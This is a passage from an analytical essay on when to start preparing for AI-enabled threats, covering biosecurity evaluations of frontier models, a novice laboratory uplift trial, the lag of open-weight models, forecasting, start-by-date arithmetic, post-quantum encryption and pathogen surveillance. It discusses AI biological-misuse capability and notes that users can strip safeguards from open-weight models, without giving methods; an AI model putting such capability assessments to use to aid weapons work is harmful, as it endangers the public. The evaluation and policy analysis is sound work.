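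OpenAI's findings are similar. The company rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capability (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). It also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version without safeguards could suggest dangerous ideas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. Two people's judgement is weak evidence, but it agrees with what Anthropic's graders saw. Together, the results suggest that AI help with known pathogens is closer than help with new ones.

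Such tests can err in either direction. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's September findings, agrees that Mythos 5.1 had probably not passed the higher threshold but notes that the decision may have rested on fewer than ten experts. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have done better with more. Anthropic also did not report any outside check of its biological and chemical findings. Mowshowitz agrees with the company's decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in advance. His doubt seems fair, because a threshold that depends on graders' overall impressions may be recognisable only after a model has crossed it.

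### Trials with novices in a laboratory

Controlled trials come closest to measuring when a small group could act. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Instructors taught them laboratory safety and how to use AI models, but no biology.

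Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it 2.6 times. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

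One reading is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people acquire by doing and find hard to write down, and that AI cannot supply it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this by reading the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having ordered the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) finished, so the handwork looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also ordered wrong pieces. Only 29 used the right pieces with a suitable method in their last attempt, and the success rate among those 29 was 41%.

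The 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who chose correctly were probably also more careful at the bench. Even so, bad advice from the models explains part of the disappointing result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. Any trial this long tests models that are out of date by the time policymakers see the results.

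The remaining barrier may be lower than it sounds. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from long laboratory experience that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Automation could reduce the need for skill further. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built a laboratory in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still set up the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some breakdowns, and that the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules. The demonstrations don't show that a novice could do dangerous work there, but this kind of automation means that trials done entirely by hand may come to understate what novices can do.

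### Extending trends and looking for surprises

Forecasters can also plot past results and extend the trend. This takes little effort and depends less on the forecaster's feelings than a survey does. It works best for quantities that change smoothly and have no ceiling. Test scores cannot exceed 100%, and once models approach that limit, a slightly better model and a much better one get nearly the same score. Nobody knows what VCT score corresponds to an extra 1% of risk either, so even a perfect forecast of the score would leave the date of the threat uncertain.

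Success in long tasks is especially hard to extrapolate. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a novice has the same chance of getting each one right, with no second attempts. If the chance per step rises from 60% to 75%, the share of novices who complete the procedure rises from under 1% to about 6%. If the chance per step rises by the same amount again, to 90%, the share reaches 35%. Someone who tracked only the completion rate would see little change and then a sudden jump.

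Real participants can retry steps, as they could in the trial, so the jump would be less abrupt. But the example still gives a reason to doubt the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected after their panel had learned the result. The median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Progress could be that slow, but watching the intermediate steps, where AI users were already ahead, would be wiser than waiting for the completion rate to rise.

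Horizon scanning is a less formal method, in which analysts read new research, talk to scientists and look for developments that nobody has thought to forecast. It produces a list of possibilities, usually without dates, but is the method most likely to catch something new. Scientists recognised the danger of mirror bacteria this way, before anyone could make them. The method fails when the important work is secret, or when the analysts cannot tell a dangerous discovery from a harmless one.

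Computers may not be much help with the second problem yet. Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, tested three leading prediction tools on 13 well-studied pairs of virus proteins and the human receptors they bind to. Each missed between four and six pairs. Two missed the pairing that lets the COVID-19 virus enter human cells, and none predicted binding for any of four altered forms of that virus's protein that had bound in laboratory tests. The test was small and the tools are more than a year old, but if software cannot reliably recognise well-studied viruses, an analyst should not count on it to pick out a dangerous new design from a journal article. Feldman and Feldman conclude that governments should put more effort into responding quickly to whatever appears.

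### How spread shortens the warning

When small groups will pose a threat depends largely on when a capability reaches an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. A company can block dangerous requests to a closed model and watch for people trying to get round the block. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

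The delay between closed and open-weight models is short. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer delay in cybersecurity.

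If evaluators discover a dangerous capability in a closed model on the day of its release, the warning time for attacks by small groups is roughly the delay until an open-weight model catches up, plus the time the attackers need to put it to use, minus the time officials take to accept the finding. For illustration, if the attackers need six months and the officials two, a three-month delay gives seven months of warning and a seven-month delay gives eleven. Either would be far too short for the 36-month project in the earlier example, but the four extra months could determine whether a country that already owns respirators gets them to hospitals in time.

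Neither measured delay transfers directly to biology. General benchmarks heavily weight skills such as programming and mathematics, and a developer could catch up in those without catching up in virology. If developers left hazardous biology out of a model's training data, its delay in biology would be longer, though others might later remove some of the added delay by training the model on published papers. Cybersecurity is a closer comparison because it also involves misuse. But a hacker can carry out a whole attack on a computer, whereas a biological attacker with a downloaded model still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in it.

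Some developers of specialised biological AI tools keep the details private to prevent misuse. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test of how much protection this gives, in which AI agents try to reconstruct such tools from limited public information. When SecureBio ran the test on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, the model scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks, beating the published tool in some cases. A tool that its developers never release may therefore spread anyway, after a delay that depends on how good general-purpose agents have become.

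If Raschka's figure is right, anyone in December 2026 could download a model about as capable as the best closed models of early September. Mythos 5.1 dates from early September, and Anthropic thought it could give meaningful help with a known weapon. If open-weight models have kept up in biology as well as they have in general, the warning time for that kind of help has already run out.

### Whether forecasters are usually too slow

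Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scores 18 months of forecasts about AI. It finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Planners still shouldn't move every date earlier, because the forecasts about laboratory work overestimated progress.

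| Subject of the forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best virologists on the VCT | After 2030 (most participants) | By April 2025 |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
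| Novices with AI who complete the core laboratory tasks | 27% (median) | 5.2% |
| Novices with only the internet who complete them | 12% (median) | 6.6% |

The first three outcomes did not require anyone to handle cells or equipment. In the laboratory, forecasters expected too much of AI and of novices working without it. The superforecasters, who had done badly in Todd's comparison, came closest, predicting 16% success with AI and 8% without. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was when they first learned it. But they may have misjudged beginners more than they misjudged AI, since they predicted that AI would multiply success by about 1.3, which is closer to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.4 than the doubling the superforecasters predicted.

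This evidence comes from one trial and fairly small groups of forecasters, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Still, it would be unwise to assume that forecasters underestimate AI as much for physical threats as they do for tasks on computers. The trial is not very reassuring either, because if models from 2026 no longer give the bad advice that held participants back, the forecasters who expected a large effect may only have been a year or two early. A reasonable planner would assume an earlier date for when AI can supply the knowledge, but keep a wide range for when a novice can use it.

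The probability of an actual epidemic is even harder to check. Ten years without such an epidemic is by far the most likely outcome whether the true risk is 0.3% a year or 1.5%, so it would tell us very little about which estimate was right. Parry and colleagues' panel lowered its median estimate only from 0.3% to 0.2% after learning that novices had done so poorly, and its members' answers moved much closer together. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so some of the agreement may reflect a wish to agree.

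### Planning without a reliable date

Some official planning rules handle this uncertainty by leaving out distant threats. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those officials think less likely than once in 100,000 years. The expert estimate of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic is 300 times that minimum, although not every such epidemic would reach Britain. The time limit is the bigger problem, because if a new threat enters the assessment only when it is two years away, any defence that takes more than two years to prepare will be late even if work begins the same day.

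A correct forecast of the general kind of threat may also fail to produce the right defences. An influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without symptoms.

Mengesha and colleagues propose planning by capability instead. Officials would write a varied set of scenarios, without trying to decide which is most likely, and ask what the government would have to be able to do in each. For every capability, they would judge whether it would help, whether the response would fail without it, and whether a competent government could improvise it in time. To judge the last, they would compare lead time with warning time, which they could do separately for fast and slow crises. They would prioritise capabilities useful in many scenarios and cheap protection against the worst ones.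 Defence planners and those responsible for Dutch flood protection already use related methods.

In a pilot covering four kinds of AI threat, including biological ones, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities and judged that a government could not reliably improvise 12 of the 13. The ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. The biological scenarios had fewer capabilities without a substitute than the scenarios about losing control of AI. At most two people rated each capability, and the researchers put little weight on the rankings. The list covers what governments can do, such as coordinating or containing, so a health ministry could not use it to decide how many respirators to buy.

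Planning by capability still requires some prediction. Even if nobody assigns probabilities to the scenarios, choosing which ones to include has the same effect. When the United States drew up 15 scenarios for emergency planning, 12 of them concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also weighted towards terrorism. The bigger problem for slow preparations is that, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, their method identifies what a government should have but not when to invest in it. A ministry that can fund only half the list this year still needs at least a rough range of dates for the threats to decide which half cannot wait.

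## Deciding what to start now and what can wait

A vague forecast is enough to set a starting date, provided the planner reads the right date off it. The *start-by date* is the latest date on which a preparation can begin and still be ready in time, at a chosen level of risk. To find it, a planner chooses an acceptable chance of being late, looks up the date by which the threat has that chance of having arrived, and subtracts the lead time and a margin for overruns:

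start-by date = *t*(*p*) − *L* − *m*.

Here *p* is the acceptable chance, *t*(*p*) the matching date in the forecast, *L* the lead time and *m* the margin.

### The early date and the median date

Suppose a defence takes three years to put in place, and the planner adds a year because such projects usually overrun. The forecast in this table is invented.

| Chance that the threat has arrived | By the end of | Start-by date (end of) |
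|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| 10% | 2030 | 2026 |
| 25% | 2033 | 2029 |
| 50% | 2037 | 2033 |

Given the same forecast and the same project, a ministry that plans around the median can wait until the end of 2033, while one that accepts only a 10% chance of being late has to begin this month, seven years earlier. A ministry that relies on the median has an even chance of being late if the project uses up its margin. The median is still tempting to use because surveys usually report it first.

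For a planner who will accept only a 5% risk, the start-by date passed a year ago. The ministry can still begin now and accept a somewhat higher risk, pay to shorten the lead time, or protect fewer people at first.

The margin is a crude allowance for not knowing the lead time. A planner with records of similar projects can instead estimate how likely each lead time is. Suppose the work has a 70% chance of taking three years and a 30% chance of taking five. If it begins at the end of 2026, it will finish at the end of 2029 or 2031. The chance that the threat has arrived is 5% by the first date and about 15% by the second, so the overall chance of being late is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%. This assumes that the lead time and the threat's arrival date are unrelated, which may be optimistic, since whatever brings a threat forward may also delay the work by keeping suppliers busy.

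The acceptable chance of being late should depend on the cost of the defence and the damage it would prevent. Having a defence ready a year earlier helps only if the threat arrives in that year. If the chance of that is *h*, and the defence would then prevent damage worth *D*, the extra year is worth paying for as long as it costs less than *h* × *D*. At the experts' estimate of 0.3% a year for a large human-caused epidemic, a defence that would prevent $100 billion of damage is worth up to $300 million more if it is ready a year earlier. The acceptable chance of being late is therefore much smaller for a cheap defence against an enormous loss than for an expensive defence against a moderate one.

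### Why a plan to act on a warning sign can fail

Many governments would rather wait for a warning sign than rely on a forecast. If the lead time *L* is longer than the warning time *W*, a defence started when the sign appears will be ready *L* − *W* too late. With the seven to eleven months of warning in the earlier illustration, a defence with a three-year lead time would be 25 to 29 months late.

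Computer security offers a recent example of short warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), more than 100 companies wrote in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some of the signatories sell AI or security services, so they have a commercial interest in making the threat seem urgent. If they are right, a hospital still has time to install software updates, but probably not to replace old machines that no longer receive them.

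AI developers have adopted a more careful version of the same idea, called *if-then commitments*. A company names a dangerous capability in advance (the "if") and the safety measures it will take when a model has it (the "then"), so it does not have to predict when that will happen. Mengesha and colleagues think governments could use such commitments too, but only if they know well before the threshold who will act, with what authority and with what resources. They also warn that people may disagree about where a threshold lies or whether anyone has crossed it, as has happened in climate negotiations. Such disputes reduce the warning time. Developers' published thresholds differ, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that one has been crossed.

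A planner can respond by choosing an earlier sign, but this means more false alarms. If a sign comes four years before the threat but is wrong half the time, a government that always acts on it pays for two defences for every threat that materialises. That may well be acceptable for a stockpile but not for a network of factories. Warning signs work best for the last step of preparation. For example, a ministry that has already stockpiled masks can reasonably wait for an outbreak before sending them out.

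### Encryption and Mosca's inequality

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets a computer check the digital signature on a file. The common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one that large, and engineers disagree about when anybody will. The replacement is *post-quantum cryptography*, which NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) defines as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. These algorithms run on ordinary computers.

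Anyone who records encrypted messages today can read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA) believes that adversaries are already recording messages for this purpose, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, turned this problem into a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years an organisation needs to replace its encryption, and *z* the number of years until somebody can break the old kind. Some messages will go out under the old encryption until the replacement is complete, *y* years from now. The last of them must stay secret for another *x* years, which is until *x* + *y* years from now. If

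*x* + *y* > *z*,

somebody will be able to read at least some of the data while it still matters.

This adds a term to the start-by rule, because the organisation has to begin *x* + *y* years before the break. Suppose replacement takes five years and the break comes in 2040. A shop whose payment messages lose their value within days can wait until 2035 to begin. A company whose merger plans must stay secret for three years should begin by 2032. A hospital that must protect its patients' records for 20 years should have begun by 2015. If it begins in 2027, a record it sends in 2031 under the old encryption will stay secret for only nine years. The hospital should still hurry, because finishing a year sooner puts another year of records under the new encryption.

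The break date in the inequality should be an early estimate, because an organisation that uses the median for *z* accepts an even chance of exposing the data.

Signatures are usually less urgent, because an attacker who learns to forge them in 2040 gains little from having copied them in 2026. But a satellite or an industrial controller may check signatures with hardware that can't be changed, in which case the lead time includes the life of the equipment.

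### From the standards call of 2016 to today's deadlines

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for post-quantum algorithms in December 2016. It received 82 proposals and accepted 69 as complete. Researchers then publicly tried to break the algorithms over several rounds. NIST chose the first winners in 2022 and published three finished standards in August 2024, seven years and eight months after the call.

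Much of that time was spent letting people try to break the candidates. In 2022, after more than four years of public scrutiny, two researchers in Belgium broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on live internet connections in 2019, but combined it with conventional encryption so that an attacker would have to break both. SIKE's failure therefore left those connections no less secure than conventional encryption alone.

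Now that a published standard has made replacement possible, governments have set deadlines for it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order of June 2026 covers other federal systems, but accounts of its deadlines differ. Otto reports that it moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that agencies still have until 2035 to finish, with earlier dates for the most important systems. A law firm's summary, *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, also limits the early dates to high-value and high-impact systems, which must adopt quantum-resistant key agreement by the end of 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. Mosca's reasoning supports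 changing key agreement first, because recorded messages are already at risk. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) says the Commerce Department must complete a pilot migration by the end of 2027.

Google's own target is 2029. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

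### The announcements of December 2026

Two separate discoveries that are easy to confuse became public within a week. The first was Anthropic's research, published on 30 November, on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's three new standards. Anthropic described a theoretical quantum attack that has no practical effect today, but became "somewhat less confident" in the long-term mathematics of the two standards. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the NCSC saw no threat to post-quantum cryptography and advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables.

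The second concerned the encryption people use now. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Otto's report connected this with the lattice research. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that the discovery was new and valid, but that it was separate from that research and concerned other algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) adds that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

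Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave their own account on 5 December, saying that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

NIST had planned for a different threat, quantum computers. Somebody has to build a quantum computer, and outsiders can follow much of the progress towards one. A mathematical weakness, however, may give no sign until somebody finds it, and the finder may not tell anyone. Exploiting the new weaknesses might still take a quantum computer, but Whitehouse declined to say whether it does. Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the affected algorithms. The NSA published a list of unapproved methods to remove, including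 some that websites and cryptocurrencies use, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

An organisation that used only the quantum forecast would have set its start-by date too late. If there is a 10% chance that a quantum computer breaks a code by a certain date, and an independent 10% chance that new mathematics does, the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The combined chance therefore reaches 10% earlier than either forecast alone would suggest. The same problem arises in biology, where a defence against epidemics has to allow for natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks together.

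### What the early start made possible

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own encryption over several years. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. They can do so because the replacement, post-quantum encryption, already exists. Whitehouse says it protects about 70% of Britain's internet traffic. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, advises ordinary users just to keep their software up to date while the industry does the urgent work.

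If NIST had issued its call for proposals in December 2026 and taken as long as it did the first time, the standards would have arrived in August 2034. AI would surely have shortened that wait. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Trying to break the candidates, which took people years, might therefore take months.

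Checking the results is not always quick. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that anyone can verify the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is subtler, and even a computer-checked proof may need human experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. After that, manufacturers and software companies would still have to adopt the standard.

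The 70% figure also makes the transition look more complete than it is. A few very large companies carry much of the world's internet traffic, and they update their software constantly. Some of the remaining traffic depends on systems that nobody has updated for years. The NSA's instructions suggest what work is needed: organisations should list where they use public-key algorithms, modernise the systems that issue and check digital certificates, upgrade their web connections, and decide what to do about equipment that no update can fix. AI should greatly speed up the listing, since it can search code, but it will help much less with replacing equipment such as the controller in a pumping station.

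The success was partly luck, because NIST had asked for methods that resist quantum computers, and those methods happen not to share the newly found weaknesses. The timing was lucky too. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing and testing replacements. Green's one exception was if AI defeated all the hard problems cryptographers rely on. The lattice research is a mild reminder of that possibility, and a reason to make the new algorithms easy to replace as well.

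### The case for waiting

Some projects finish sooner if they start later. Andrew Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) considers a voyage to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. If engineers keep building faster ships, a crew that leaves early may be overtaken by a later one. But a civilisation that always waits for the next ship never leaves. Kennedy's *wait calculation* finds the departure date that gives the earliest arrival.

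In its simplest form, suppose the journey would take *T* years at today's speed and the available speed grows at a steady rate *r*. A crew that waits *w* years arrives after

*w* + *T*e^(−*rw*)

years. Waiting one more year costs a year, and it pays only while it cuts the journey by more than a year. The best moment to leave is therefore when the journey time has fallen to 1/*r*. If speeds grow by 2% a year, a crew facing a 500-year journey should wait about 115 years and then travel for 50. It arrives after 165 years instead of 500.

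Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues had applied the same logic to computers in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), a half-serious paper by astronomers. They assumed that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take less than about 26 months then finishes soonest if it is started at once. One that would take 60 months finishes after 48, including the wait, if the researchers do something else for about 22 months and then buy a better computer.

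Most preparations gain much less from waiting because some of their steps take a fixed amount of time. The earlier project had 12 compressible months and 24 fixed ones. If AI doubles the speed of the compressible work every six months, the best wait is just under three months, which brings the finish forward by about two weeks. Even if the speed doubled every three months, the gain would be only about three months. A team that can switch to faster AI during the project, unlike Kennedy's crew, who could not upgrade on the way, gains nothing by waiting.

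Waiting can also bring information. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025) discusses the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. People know too little about a new technology's effects to control it well, but by the time they know enough, it is too established to change easily. The usual remedy is to keep designs flexible. De Jong points out that flexibility cannot remove every risk, and gives the threat from quantum computers to existing security as an example. If somebody has already copied an encrypted message, switching to a new algorithm will not protect that copy.

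Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open *option value*. Suppose a ministry can build a plant for $100 million, using a method that has a 50% chance of working. If the method works, the plant will bring $240 million in benefits. In a year, the ministry will know whether the method works. Building now is worth 0.5 × 240 − 100 = $20 million on average. Waiting a year and building only if the method works is worth 0.5 × (240 − 100) = $70 million on average, so the freedom to decide later adds $50 million.

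That figure leaves out the cost of being late. If a year's delay adds ten percentage points to the chance that the plant misses the threat, the delay costs 0.5 × 0.1 × 240 = $12 million on average, and waiting is still the better choice. Building at once would be better only if the delay added more than about 42 percentage points.

This is a strong argument, and better AI often makes it stronger by bringing the information sooner. It fails if the information will arrive after the start-by date, or if waiting can't be undone, as with this winter's sewage samples, which can't be collected later.

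### Who will be there to do the work

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord asked a related question about existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects: does a year of work do more good now or nearer the danger? People working far ahead cannot see clearly what will help, which is a reason to do detailed work late. Other work benefits from an early start. A field's direction is easier to change before it has gone far down the wrong path, and people who train or recruit others now can multiply the work available later. For biological defence, this suggests training managers of large projects now and leaving the details of an outbreak plan until the likely threats are clearer.

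In 2015 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to do more of the detailed work early as well. Nobody knows when a threat will come. If it comes soon, the few people working on it today will have to deal with it alone, so each of them matters more than if it comes late, after many others have had time to work on it.

The size of this effect depends on how quickly returns fall. Suppose that each doubling of the total work raises the chance of success by the same amount. One more person-year then adds half as much to a total of 2,000 person-years as to a total of 1,000. By the estimate given earlier, about 160 people work full-time on the biological risks to human survival, so they will do about 640 person-years of work by the end of 2030. In the invented forecast, the threat has a 10% chance of arriving by then and a 40% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2037. If people will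 have done ten times as much work by the time the threat arrives in the later case, a person-year aimed at the early case is worth (10/40) × 10 = 2.5 times as much as one aimed at the later case, even though the early case is only a quarter as likely.

Later AI would widen this difference. If AI can do the equivalent of many thousands of person-years of research by 2034, an extra human year spent now on a threat that arrives after that adds almost nothing. But the calculation treats all work as interchangeable, which is more reasonable for research than for physical work such as building warehouses. It also doesn't justify a project that cannot be finished by 2030, so for the early case a planner should choose projects that people can complete by then.

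### Ways to avoid an all-or-nothing choice

A government can start only the slow steps of a defence now and commit money in stages. For example, a three-year project might spend 5% of its budget on a year of design and permits, 60% on a year of construction, and the rest on a year of production. If the 10% date is the end of 2030 and the government wants a one-year margin, design and permits must begin by the end of 2026, construction by the end of 2027, and production by the end of 2028. The government checks the forecast again at the end of 2027, before construction begins. If the 10% date has moved to 2033, it can postpone construction for three years, having spent only 5% of the budget.

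If $10 million of the $100 million plant's cost covers a first year of permits and site work, the ministry can spend that now and decide about the other $90 million when it knows whether the method works. The average value of this approach is −10 + 0.5 × (240 − 90) = $65 million, compared with $20 million for building at once and $58 million for waiting and being late.

Stages also have a practical weakness, because each decision point gives a finance ministry a chance to cancel, and the team may leave or a permit may expire during a pause. The government can reduce these risks by setting out in advance what evidence would justify a pause, and letting work continue automatically unless that evidence appears.

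Some options cost very little. An organisation buying equipment can insist on being able to change its encryption later, which security specialists call *cryptographic agility*. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) makes this part of the move to post-quantum methods because cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. A controller that a factory buys this month may still be running in 2040, and the NSA warned in December that organisations without cryptographic agility may have to replace hardware at great cost. A health ministry can similarly pay a manufacturer to reserve part of its output, though the contract is worth much less if the manufacturer has promised the same output to several countries that will all need it at the same time.

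Institutions can also prepare now so that AI can help them sooner. If a health agency takes nine months to approve a new model for use on patient data, it must wait that long to use a model that could analyse an outbreak in an hour. The agency could start the approval process now, at the cost of a few officials' salaries. Since models change every few months, the approval should cover any model that passes a stated test, rather than one named product. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building and testing AI tools for decision-making early enough that people are using them widely once progress accelerates.

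Laboratories can also start preparing their data now. They can ask patients to consent to later analysis of their samples, and they can record failed experiments as well as successful ones, because a model trained only on successes will have trouble learning what goes wrong. They can also store samples with known contents, so they can find out within days whether a new model reads them correctly. Biology will also need its own collection of tests, like the one the Bun project had, and researchers can start building it without knowing what future models will look like.

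Finally, a government can try to delay the threat. A year's delay moves the start-by date of every defence a year later. Anthropic and OpenAI are trying something similar by withholding their methods, restricting access to the findings and strengthening the safeguards on their models. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Nobody can measure how much time a delay has gained, so if officials think it is between three months and three years, they should move the start-by date only three months later.

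The following examples assume a 10% date about four years away. Someone who expected the threat much later could move several of them down the list.

| Preparation | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage samples from ordinary winters | Start now | Nobody can collect them afterwards |
| Approval for health agencies to use AI on their data | Start now | It costs little and would otherwise delay every later use |
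| New encryption for records that must stay secret for decades | Start now | Eavesdroppers may already be copying them |
| Masks for essential workers | Start now | Warning of an outbreak may be shorter than delivery times |
| A vaccine factory | Stage | Design and permits are slow but cheap; construction is expensive |
| Better air filters in all buildings | Stage | Hospitals need them first, and robots may later help with offices |
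| Searching for drug candidates by hand | Wait | Later AI will do it much faster |
| Rewriting a health agency's stock-control software | Wait | AI can already do such work in days if good tests exist |

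## Building a system that detects unknown pathogens

Most laboratory tests for infection look for one organism at a time. The most common method, the *polymerase chain reaction* (PCR), makes millions of copies of a short, preselected stretch of genetic material. If the sample lacks that stretch, the test is negative, whatever else the sample contains. *Metagenomic sequencing* instead reads all the genetic material in a sample, so a laboratory can notice an organism that nobody thought to look for. A monitoring system is *pathogen-agnostic* if it can detect any disease-causing organism without anyone knowing which one to expect.

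Tests for chosen organisms are cheap and sensitive, and they have had successes. Cooke's *Preparing for the unknown* gives the example of London in 2022, when health authorities found poliovirus in the sewage although Britain had officially been free of polio since 2003. The government responded at once. But laboratories found the virus because they were already checking sewage for polio, and the same checks would have missed an unknown virus.

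Sequencing and PCR testing work well together. In January 2020, a Berlin laboratory published a PCR test for the new coronavirus within days after its genome was released. A country that can sequence a new pathogen early can therefore soon look for it with ordinary tests in hundreds of places.

### Choosing what to sample

One bottle of sewage can represent a whole city, including those who feel well or never see a doctor, but any pathogens in it are diluted. A sequencing machine reads genetic material in short fragments, and the sequence of each fragment is called a *read*. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues analysed 481 sewage samples from four earlier studies. Viruses that infect people made up about 2.5 to 18 of every million reads, depending on the study.

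Nasal swabs contain far more of a respiratory virus, but each swab samples only one person. If a fraction *q* of travellers carry the virus, the chance that *n* swabs include at least one carrier is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If one traveller in a thousand is a carrier, 3,000 swabs give a 95% chance of including one. If one in ten thousand is, the same chance requires 30,000 swabs. Laboratories can save money by pooling swabs and sequencing them together, but pooling dilutes the virus from a carrier's swab.

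If a virus hardly appears in the nose or the gut, it is better to look for it in blood. Blood banks already collect blood from large numbers of healthy adults, but donors are not representative of the whole population.

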